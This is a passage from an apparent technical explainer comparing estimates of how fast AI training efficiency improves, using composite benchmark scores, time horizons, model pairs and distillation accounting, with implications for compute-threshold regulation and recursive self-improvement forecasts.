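C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same sigmoid as before. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model therefore needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI.

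The formula can put two tests on the same scale. Suppose tests A and B both have a slope of 0.1, and model X scores 50% on A and 20% on B. Because X scores 50% on A, its capability equals A's difficulty. On B, 0.1 · (C − D) must equal ln(0.2 / 0.8), or −1.39, so B is 13.9 points harder than A. If a later model Y takes only test B and scores 50%, it is 13.9 points more capable than X.

In practice the slopes are unknown and the scores are noisy. Epoch AI therefore fits every capability, difficulty and slope at once, and leaves out models with fewer than four scores in the informative middle range. The fit does not use release dates or training compute.

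The resulting scores have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. Epoch AI notes that new results can slightly change old models' scores, but that adding a harder benchmark does not reset the scale.

### Turning capability into compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and used it to estimate efficiency. Their data has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all the possible combinations. They used a different unit from the ECI, in which GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

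C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the training recipe. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take model families whose members share a recipe and differ in compute. Plot capability against ln F within each family. The slope is k.
2. Calculate b = C − k · ln F for every model with known compute.
3. Measure how much b rises per year among models that set a capability record when they came out. This is Δb.
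4. Convert Δb into compute. Two equally capable models satisfy k · ln F₁ + b₁ = k · ln F₂ + b₂, so F₁ / F₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / k). The yearly saving is exp(Δb / k).

The three model families with enough data were LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. Better recipes added 0.297 units a year at fixed compute. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

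That figure depends heavily on the choice of family. The table gives the results from each family's slope, with 95% intervals for the saving.

| Family used for the slope | k | Δb per year | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) |

Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope, but they cannot explain why it is so low and have no strong reason to exclude it. Their overall range is 1- to 50-fold.

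### Why the slope matters so much

The slope k enters the calculation twice. A low k credits compute with less of the observed progress, which leaves more for the recipe, and it also makes each unit of recipe quality equivalent to more compute. If frontier capability grows by g units a year while compute grows G-fold, then Δb is g − k · ln G, and the yearly saving is

exp(g / k) / G

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Together with their values for k and Δb, this implies that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of four- to fivefold growth for frontier models.

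The choice of period matters as much as the slope. They found that the best break point in the trend was in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. The next table uses these rates in the formula, assuming 4.5-fold compute growth throughout.

| Capability growth per year | Saving if k = 0.20 | Saving if k = 0.168 | Saving if k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (before April 2024) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
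| 0.55 (whole period) | 3.5 | 5.9 | 22 |
| 0.69 (after April 2024) | 7.0 | 13 | 69 |

The middle row is close to the paper's own results. The table's entries range from 1.3-fold to 69-fold, a wider spread than that of published estimates, even though they all use the same capability scale. A researcher who reports a rate from a composite score therefore has to give the slope and the dates with it.

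The break is uncertain. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues set for declaring an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, their test falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

### Other ways to get a rate from the same scores

The paper's appendix tries several alternatives, and they disagree about as much as the three families do.

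| Approach | Yearly saving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from Llama families, record-setting models | 6 (1 to 50) | Twelve models determine the slope |
| Same slope, models with the best recipe at each date | 9 (3 to 40) | Same |
| Distilled models and Qwen 2.5 included | About 5 | Training compute leaves out the stronger model that supplied training data |
| Slope from all models, record-setting models | 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5) | Slope is too steep |
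| Slope from all models, best recipes | 3.5 (2.6 to 4.8) | Slope is too steep |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20 (7 to 40) | Compute and date rise together |
| Direct comparison of equally capable models | 2 to 400, median about 10 | Few models at each level |

The two lowest results have a known bias, because fitting a line through models with different recipes attributes the recipes' gains to compute. A rate of about 3 is therefore best read as a low estimate, and the narrow intervals around these results do not include this error.

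Direct comparison avoids k. Ho and colleagues took a narrow band of capability, found the first model in it, and tracked later models that reached the band with less compute. This method needs the fewest assumptions, but a single pair of models can produce an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Ho and colleagues put the method in an appendix for this reason.

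### Matching models on the Artificial Analysis index

In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Scher mainly used direct comparison to estimate the catch-up rate, which is how fast the minimum compute needed to reach an already achieved capability falls. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis index, which at the time weighted ten benchmarks equally.

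For each threshold from 5 to 60 points, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. He also gave each threshold a subjective weight.

| Score threshold | Models on the line | Yearly saving | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70 | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6 | 9 |
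| 25 | 7 | 210 | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17 | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26 | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 5.7 | 0 |

The median is 16-fold a year. The weighted mean, taken over the logarithms, is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

The 45-point threshold accounts for much of the difference. Its line covers less than seven months of 2025, and a 30,000-fold yearly efficiency gain cannot be a general rate of progress. Without this threshold, the weighted mean is about 25-fold, while the median stays at 16. The median is therefore the better summary of these results, and the title figure of 60 depends heavily on this threshold.

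As a check, Scher compared two models from the same developer, Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B was trained with about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 11 times less, a rate of roughly 47-fold a year. Unlike the older model, the newer one reasons at length before it answers, but this does not explain the whole reduction, because their base models also performed about equally well.

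The method is also biased because it selects the model with the lowest compute estimate. Suppose ten models reach a threshold with the same true compute, and each estimate has a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way. The lowest of the ten estimates will typically be about 2.8 times too low. If only one model had reached the threshold a year before, the method would show nearly threefold progress when there was none. Scher ran into a version of this problem when early drafts gave rates around 200-fold, until he corrected compute figures from Epoch AI's database that were wrong for a couple of small models.

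### Objections and replies

A commenter on the post argued that the results came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Both are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training recipes, so later models could match them with less compute without any new advance. The commenter suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with such models and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

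Scher reran the analysis without the two models and got a weighted mean of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but pointed out that the drop from 57 to 44 was large, given that it probably came from removing Grok 3 alone.

The critic also thought the results varied too widely for the method to be reliable. With only the best-documented compute estimates, the rates for single thresholds ranged from 1.2-fold to 19,400-fold a year. When Scher included every model with a compute estimate, Grok 4 raised the rate for one threshold to more than 10^16-fold. Scher replied that he did not trust any particular number either. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2- to 200-fold, and he treats the analysis mainly as evidence that the rate is well above 3-fold.

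The critic agreed with Scher that 3-fold is too low for catch-up, because the standard loss-based estimate excludes post-training and distillation. Scher accepted that newer models are more likely to have training aimed at the benchmarks and that contamination grows over time, both of which inflate his rates. They disagreed about whether reasoning models' longer answers make the comparison unfair.

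Missing data is harder to correct for. GPT-4 is the first model in the dataset to pass the thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models had probably passed some of them earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scores 8.3 but has no compute estimate. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, and including it would make that line less steep.

### The forecast for September 2026

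Scher used his estimate to predict how little training compute a model would need to score 65 on the index a year after DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came out on 29 September 2025. That model scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The critic offered a competing forecast.

| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20 |
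| Critic | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | 13 |

The deadline has passed, but the index has changed too much to say who was closer. Version 4.0 introduced harder tests, and VentureBeat reported that top models scored 50 or below on it, compared with 73 on the previous version. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June 2026 that the leading score had risen to 60 on version 4.1, and by its August update Claude Opus 5 had reached 63. In early September, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from version 4.2 because it was saturated, then made the coding tasks harder in version 4.3 three days later. The best models scored 53 on version 4.3.

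Three weeks before the deadline, no model of any size was near 65 on the scale in use at the time. Taken literally, the forecast is about the compute of a model that did not exist. To resolve it as intended, someone would have to test the small models released by the deadline on the ten original benchmarks. A forecast about the least compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the new version would avoid the change of scale, but it would measure progress on different tasks.

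Even a clean result might not have settled much. At the standard loss-based rate of 2.8-fold a year, the answer would have been about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is inside Scher's interval and only slightly outside the critic's. A forecast stated in ECI points would have been easier to grade, since adding new benchmarks leaves that scale roughly unchanged.

### Time horizon as a yardstick

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. Unlike a composite of benchmark scores, the time horizon has a natural unit.

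Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived an efficiency rate from it. They assumed that the horizon H depends only on effective compute (training compute F times recipe efficiency A):

ln H = constant + γ · (ln F + ln A)

The calculation is the same as with the ECI, with ln H in place of capability and γ in place of k. Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every 7 months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. If growth in effective compute alone produced this, effective compute grew about 14-fold a year. After accounting for growth in training compute, they attribute about 3.5-fold a year to better recipes, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37.

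The central figure is close to the loss-based rate of 2.8, although it includes post-training and the loss-based rate does not. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the estimate of γ comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Whitfill and colleagues measured the Llama horizons directly, but less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores.

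They also had to correct for training choices. Every Llama 3.1 model was trained on the same amount of text regardless of size, so the family does not follow a compute-optimal path. They used the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to calculate the least compute needed to reach each model's predicted loss, and plotted that instead of actual training compute. After the correction, a single slope explained 95% of the variation within families, up from 91%. An estimate in hours of human work therefore depends on a pretraining scaling law as well as benchmark accuracy.

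The estimate again depends heavily on the period measured. Ho and colleagues note that Kwa and colleagues saw a possible shift in 2024 from a 7-month doubling time to a 4-month one. If γ and the growth of training compute stayed the same, a 4-month doubling time would raise the annual saving from 3.5-fold to about 25-fold.

This explains most of the gap between the two studies. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises by about 3.69 for each unit of their capability scale, and this relation accounts for 85% of the variation. It converts a γ of 0.454 to a k of 0.12, the same slope that gave a 20-fold saving with Llama 3.1. The two estimates of the benefit of compute therefore agree for recent model families, but the studies cover different periods. The main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* starts in 2023, while Whitfill and colleagues use the slower trend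 since 2019.

γ also shows some sign of falling as compute grows. The horizon levels off slightly for the largest models in each family, and a curved fit explains 97% of the variation. If the benefit of compute shrinks with scale, recipes must have contributed more at the frontier than the central estimate implies.

The rate may also depend on how much compute developers have for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it does, so in their model halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, AI systems in their model reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The assumption rules out a software-only acceleration, and Whitfill and colleagues call it contestable.

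### One number for many abilities

A composite score treats ability as one-dimensional, which is not quite accurate because models' rankings can differ by domain. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the general index in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167.

Astra's 6-point gap between mathematics and software corresponds to a 3.5- to 8-fold difference in training compute. This conversion uses the slopes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and a ratio of roughly 24 ECI points per unit of that paper's scale, which comes from matching the two anchor models on both scales. An efficiency estimate could change by that much if the researcher used a mathematics index instead of a software one.

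Ho and colleagues saw similar patterns in older models. Given their overall capability, Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse than expected on GeoBench, a test of locating photographs. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham in which two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is close to general capability, and the other is strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics. The first component is strong enough to make a single scale useful for long trends, but such a scale is less suitable for comparing two developers with different specialities.

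The straight line against log compute is another simplification, under which a better recipe adds the same capability at every budget. Suppose instead that an old recipe has a slope of 0.15 and a new one 0.18, and that they perform equally at some small budget. The new recipe's compute-equivalent gain is then 2.5 at 100 times that budget and 6.3 at 10,000 times. Ho and colleagues recognise this possibility but had too few models at widely different budgets to test for it.

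### Which benchmarks go in

The choice of benchmarks can favour recent models. Scher acknowledges that the Artificial Analysis index probably does, because it gives heavy weight to tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps, and two years earlier hardly anyone trained models for such tasks. An old model then scores low partly because its developers had other aims, which makes it easy for a small new model to overtake it.

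He argues in defence that old tests have the opposite fault. Someone who wants to know what it will cost to train a useful model next year should measure usefulness by next year's tasks. That is reasonable for a buyer, but measuring how fast a fixed ability becomes cheaper requires tests that stay the same. An index that its publisher revised four times between June and September 2026 is poorly suited to that purpose.

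Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers target particular benchmarks. They split recent benchmarks by whether a leading developer had published a score on them, and estimated models' capabilities separately from each group. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report. The difference was not statistically significant, and it equals only about a fifth of a year of frontier progress. But at their average slope, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute, so targeting of this size could noticeably distort an efficiency estimate if it affected new models more than old ones.

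Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. This matters for measuring efficiency because reliable compute figures exist mainly for open models, so these models tend to determine the trend. If their scores overstate their general ability, the estimated trend will be too fast. Private test questions reduce the problem, and Artificial Analysis raised their share of its index from 40% to 45% in version 4.3.

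Developers can build composite scores from internal benchmarks that outsiders haven't seen. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party page of notes on the organisation, Anthropic adapted the ECI code. Its version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Combining a growth rate from Anthropic's index with a slope k from the public one would mix two different units.

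## Comparing model generations and reconciling published rates

Composite scores let researchers fit a trend through dozens of models, but the trend depends on the index, the slope and the dates. A simpler check is to compare one old model with one new one. This needs no index, but any error or omission in either model's compute figure directly affects the result.

### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model with downloadable weights released in 2025, took about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU. Because the compute is about equal, this is a vertical gain. Epoch AI converts it into compute using the relation between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. From that relation, Epoch AI estimates how much compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match gpt-oss-20b,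 which implies an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests because annual gains compound over the roughly 5.2 years between the models. The total gain is about 37-fold at 2-fold a year and about 4,300-fold at 5-fold a year.

Some of the gain comes from reasoning, because gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers and the models on the curve do not. If reasoning improves MMLU scores as much as 10 times the compute would, as Ho and Berg found on harder tests, it contributes a factor of 1.6 to the yearly rate, which would fall from 5-fold to 3.2-fold without it. Newer models have also had more training on multiple-choice exams, which inflates the gain further. But the curve understates the gain by attributing the effect of later GPT models' better recipes to compute.

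The compute figure may also be incomplete. If OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b partly on text generated by a larger model, the comparison omits the larger model's training compute.

### Two Qwen models

Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with 11 times less compute than Qwen2.5-72B, which it had released seven and a half months earlier. The compute estimate for Qwen2.5-72B is based on its 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, plus 10% for post-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

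The two base models score about the same, so 11 is a fair estimate of the compute-equivalent gain from pretraining. After post-training, the newer model is clearly better, so its gain is more than 11. The base comparison is more useful because it doesn't require converting a difference in points into compute.

Part of the gain comes from mixture-of-experts designs, which developers knew of well before either model existed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes a factor of about 2 to these designs.

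The implied rate of 47-fold a year is sensitive to errors in the estimated gain because the interval is so short. If the true gain were half as large, at 5.5-fold, the yearly rate would be 15-fold. The same twofold error in the GPT-3 comparison would change its yearly rate by only 14%.

The newer model also writes much longer answers. On the ten tests that then made up the Artificial Analysis index, it produced about 60 million tokens, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, this output took about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, while the older model's took 1.2 × 10^18. The newer model therefore used about a third as much compute to take the tests, though this estimate ignores input tokens and the extra compute that long contexts require. But at outside providers' prices, its answers cost more, roughly $38 compared with $3.40 for the older model's.

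Alibaba had larger models that could have supplied training data or served as teachers for the small one. The small model's compute estimate does not include any of the larger models' compute.

### Compute that the count leaves out

The usual training-compute figure for a distilled model excludes the compute used to train its teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. If BERT already exists, this is a 30- to 40-fold reduction in training compute. Someone starting with neither model would need about 3% more compute to train both than to train BERT alone.

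An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an old recipe needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score. A new model reaches it with 5 × 10^23 FLOP by training on 1 trillion tokens generated by a 200-billion-parameter teacher. Generating those tokens took another 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the teacher took 10^25 FLOP.

| Compute included in the count | Total (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
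|---|---|---|
| The new model's own training | 5 × 10^23 | 20 |
| Also generating the data | 9 × 10^23 | 11 |
| Also a tenth of the teacher's training | 1.9 × 10^24 | 5.3 |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 1.09 × 10^25 | 0.92 |

The third row would be reasonable if ten models shared the teacher. The second row is right for a developer who wants to copy an existing capability and can already use the teacher. The last row instead shows how much compute it would take to reach the score with no stronger model to learn from.

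Known cases of distillation do not explain the fast rates from composite scores. When Ho and colleagues added distilled models and the Qwen 2.5 family to their composite-score analysis, the estimate fell from 6-fold to about 5-fold a year. However, developers seldom disclose distillation, so some models in the main analysis may also have been distilled.

Post-training is the other large omission. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier, because OpenAI focused on scaling post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 was more capable, so efficiency improved. But OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, and over such a short interval the implied annual rate depends heavily on the size of the saving. A twofold saving would imply about 5-fold progress a year, and a tenfold saving nearly 200-fold.

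Counting only pretraining would exaggerate such a saving, by a factor of about 2 if the newer model's post-training took as much compute as its pretraining and the older model's took comparatively little. Epoch AI also sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, a reasoning model released between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, from GPT-4.5. If OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5, some of GPT-4.5's compute should also count toward GPT-5's total.

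### The published rates

Most published rates concern training, but *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly the cost of running models has fallen. It multiplies token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, then fits the logarithm of the resulting price as a function of the model's score and the date. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

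To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they repeated the analysis with open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the hardware. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, a decline of about 3-fold a year remained. The overall rate of price decline depended heavily on the level of performance, ranging from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest band of GPQA Diamond scores to 31-fold for the highest.

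That 3-fold rate is close to the loss-based rate for training but does not confirm it, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one on more text, which may increase training compute.

In February 2026, Epoch AI published a best guess of 10-fold a year. The author, Anson Ho, had collected estimates whose intervals together ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. He calls the evidence shoddy, but doubts that several different methods would all suggest rapid progress by coincidence. He also expects some of the measured progress to reflect training aimed at benchmarks, so he is slightly more sceptical of the fastest rates.

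| Estimate | Yardstick | Period | Models | Post-training included? | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining loss | 2012–2023 | Small retrained models, extrapolated | No | 2.23, or 2.1 in another version of the paper | 1.8–2.6 around the 2.1, from varying the exponents |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | About a decade from 2012 | Image classifiers | Not applicable | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
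| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining loss | 2012–2023 | Over 200 evaluations | No | 2.8 | 1.5–64 |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | MMLU | 2020–2025 | One pair and a curve for GPT models | In the newer model's score | 2–5 | None |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 2019–2025 | Frontier models | Partly | 3.5 | 1.9–37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Composite score | 2023–2025 | Record-setting models | Partly | 6 | 2–50 across model families, in Epoch AI's summary |
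| Epoch AI's best guess | Judgement | Recent years | Language models generally | Yes | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Matching on the Artificial Analysis index | Composite score | 2023–2025 | Least compute at each score | Partly | 16 (median), 57 (weighted mean) | 2–200 (80%), around a best guess of 20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a GPQA Diamond score, net of hardware | 2024–2025 | Open-weight models | Yes | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |

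"Partly" means that the scores come from post-trained models while the compute figures mostly cover pretraining. The intervals are also not directly comparable, because some cover only statistical error while others cover the spread between methods or the author's own doubts.

The table leaves out the gains measured by Davidson and colleagues and by Ho and Berg, because those gains come from particular methods and are not yearly rates. Epoch AI found only one yearly figure for post-training, a 3-fold gain given in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

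### How much of the gap comes from the yardstick

The gap between 2.8 and 57 is a factor of about 20. The steps between successive central estimates divide this gap into three parts, and each part's share is measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Step | Factor | Share of the gap | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 to 16 | 3.6 | 42% | Weighted mean or median of the same results |
| 16 to 6 | 2.7 | 33% | Index, choice of models and statistical method |
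| 6 to 2.8 | 2.1 | 25% | Composite score or loss, period, and post-training |

Only the last step changes the metric from task scores to loss, and it also changes the period. By these central estimates, the change of metric explains at most a quarter of the gap. This share is uncertain, because with the slope from the Llama 3.1 family, the composite-score estimate is 20 instead of 6, and the change from composite score to loss would explain about two thirds of the gap.

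Changing the period can have a similar effect, even when the metric stays the same. Using the faster trend since 2024 raises the time-horizon rate from 3.5-fold to about 25-fold a year, and the composite-score rate from 1.8-fold to 13-fold. The 1.8-fold rate is below the loss-based rate of 2.8-fold, so task scores do not always give faster rates than loss.

The choice of metric could explain the whole gap between the published rates if loss missed a gain of about tenfold over two years. Suppose efficiency measured by loss kept improving 2.8-fold a year, and reasoning training added a one-time tenfold gain within a two-year period. Efficiency measured by task scores would then improve 2.8 × √10, or about 8.9-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's best guess. Averaged over five years, the same gain would raise the rate only to 4.4-fold a year.

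A rate of 16-fold a year, sustained for two years, would require a 33-fold gain that does not show up in loss. Reasoning and better-targeted data could plausibly provide that much. A rate of 57-fold a year would require a gain of about 410-fold. Some methods have achieved gains of that size on particular tests, but there is no good evidence of such a gain across a broad set of tests, so noise and the choice of models probably explain much of the highest estimate.

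The existing data cannot separate these causes more precisely. The main loss-based series ends in 2023, when the composite-score series begins, so an acceleration after 2023 would look the same as a difference between loss and task scores. Researchers could make progress by measuring the loss of open base models from both periods on one fixed text, then applying the same statistical method to their losses and task scores. They would still need developers' figures for post-training compute to include the finished models.

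Some errors would remain even if every study used the same measure. Ho and colleagues assume in their loss-based model that all developers have equally good recipes at any given time. Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the result in either direction, and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than his own paper's estimate.

### What the rate means for compute thresholds

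In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett considers a system in which governments ban training runs above a compute threshold and require owners of large clusters of AI chips to move them into monitored data centres. As training recipes improve, a dangerous model might need less compute than the threshold, and eventually so little that someone could train it on a small, unmonitored cluster.

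Barnett cites the range of 3- to 60-fold a year without choosing a value. The next table shows how much the choice matters. The last column gives the time until a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would take only 10^24.

| Yearly rate | Reduction in compute after two years | Months until a 100-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 50 |
| 6 | 36 | 31 |
| 16 | 256 | 20 |
| 60 | 3,600 | 13 |

If a government sets its compute threshold assuming 3-fold progress a year and the true rate is 16-fold, the threshold will be 28 times too high after two years. Barnett argues that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research as well. This argument is much stronger if progress is 60-fold a year, so that the compute requirement halves every 2 months, than if it is 3-fold and halving takes nearly 8 months.

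No rate in the table of estimates fits this purpose exactly. A loss-based rate is probably too low, because a developer trying to stay under the threshold could also use post-training and distillation. A catch-up rate from recent models may be too high, because some catch-up comes from learning from stronger models, and if the ban worked, there would be no model with the dangerous capability to learn from. Developers also achieved the historical rates while their budgets were growing. Under a cap, they would lose any efficiency gains that appear only at larger scales.

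### What the rate means for forecasts of AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in compute or human labour. In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities is above 1:

- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both grow 3-fold a year, so the return is 1.
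- The capability gained from better efficiency. They estimate 6.5 ECI points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.72.
- The extra research effort that results from one more ECI point. They have almost no direct evidence for this.

The third quantity would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a 4-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over a period when Claude models improved by 16 ECI points. That is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though the survey figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is probably not accelerating in a self-sustaining way yet, although the return may be rising.

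Their calculation uses the 3-fold rate from pretraining loss, but they also list Epoch AI's 10-fold estimate. Substituting the 10-fold rate, with nothing else changed, raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the requirement to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then be high enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

This substitution is a mistake because the efficiency rate and the ECI slope must be consistent. At 6.5 ECI points per factor of 2.72, a 10-fold efficiency gain adds 15 points a year, and 4.5-fold growth in training compute adds another 10. Frontier models improved by only about 17 points a year after April 2024, using the earlier rough conversion between the two capability scales. The 3-fold rate gives a total of about 17, so it fits the slope even though it comes from a different measure. To fit a 10-fold rate, the slope has to fall to about 4.4, which makes the requirement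 about 11%. That is still above the 9% estimate, but with less margin.

Tadepalli treats efficiency and capability as separate conditions. Efficiency is how much research output a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Improving efficiency alone leaves research held back by the tasks that still need humans, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of compute over more tasks. A composite score mixes the two, because a model can score higher either by doing familiar tasks better or by doing new ones.

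The efficiency rate in this model is for running AI systems, not training them. Tadepalli therefore gives half the weight to the 3.2-fold rate from inference prices and divides the other half equally among the loss-based rate for language models, the ImageNet rate and the part of the gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that does not depend on scale. The pooled rate is about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives a return of 1.07, just above the minimum of 1.

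The scale-independent estimate of only 1.09-fold a year noticeably affects the results. Without it, the pooled rate would be about 3-fold a year and the return would be 1.26.

For capability, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizon with data on how long people take to complete 96 tasks. Under the model's assumptions, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs humans. The central estimate is 3.45 times the minimum, so efficiency is more likely to be the limiting factor.

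Both conditions hold in 49% of draws in Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. The share is 0% among draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and 85% among those with the fastest fifth. Learning the true efficiency rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

### Choosing a yardstick and reporting the result

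The right measure depends on what the estimate is for.

| Question | Suitable yardstick |
|---|---|
| Is a new architecture or optimizer more efficient? | Loss on held-out text at several compute budgets, with a check on the intended tasks |
| Does a new dataset make a model more useful? | Scores on the intended tasks, with equal practice for both models |
| When could a small developer reproduce a known capability? | Catch-up rate on a fixed test of that capability, including distillation if a teacher is available |
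| How fast are general-purpose models improving over several years? | Composite score on a stable scale, with the slope and dates stated |
| What will it cost to do a certain job with AI? | Price per completed job, including reasoning tokens and failed attempts |
| Could AI research accelerate itself? | Efficiency on fixed tasks, with growth in the range of tasks measured separately |

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish training compute for models released since 2024, including post-training compute, and efficiency estimates at more than one scale. Outsiders cannot recover most of this information from benchmark scores. Anyone who publishes an estimate can still make it much easier to check by stating:

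1. **The exact measure of capability.** For loss, this means the text, tokenizer and context length. For a benchmark or index, it means the version, prompt format and reasoning setting.
2. **The reference recipe and compute budget.** A gain over an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP says little about a gain over a recent Transformer at 10^25.
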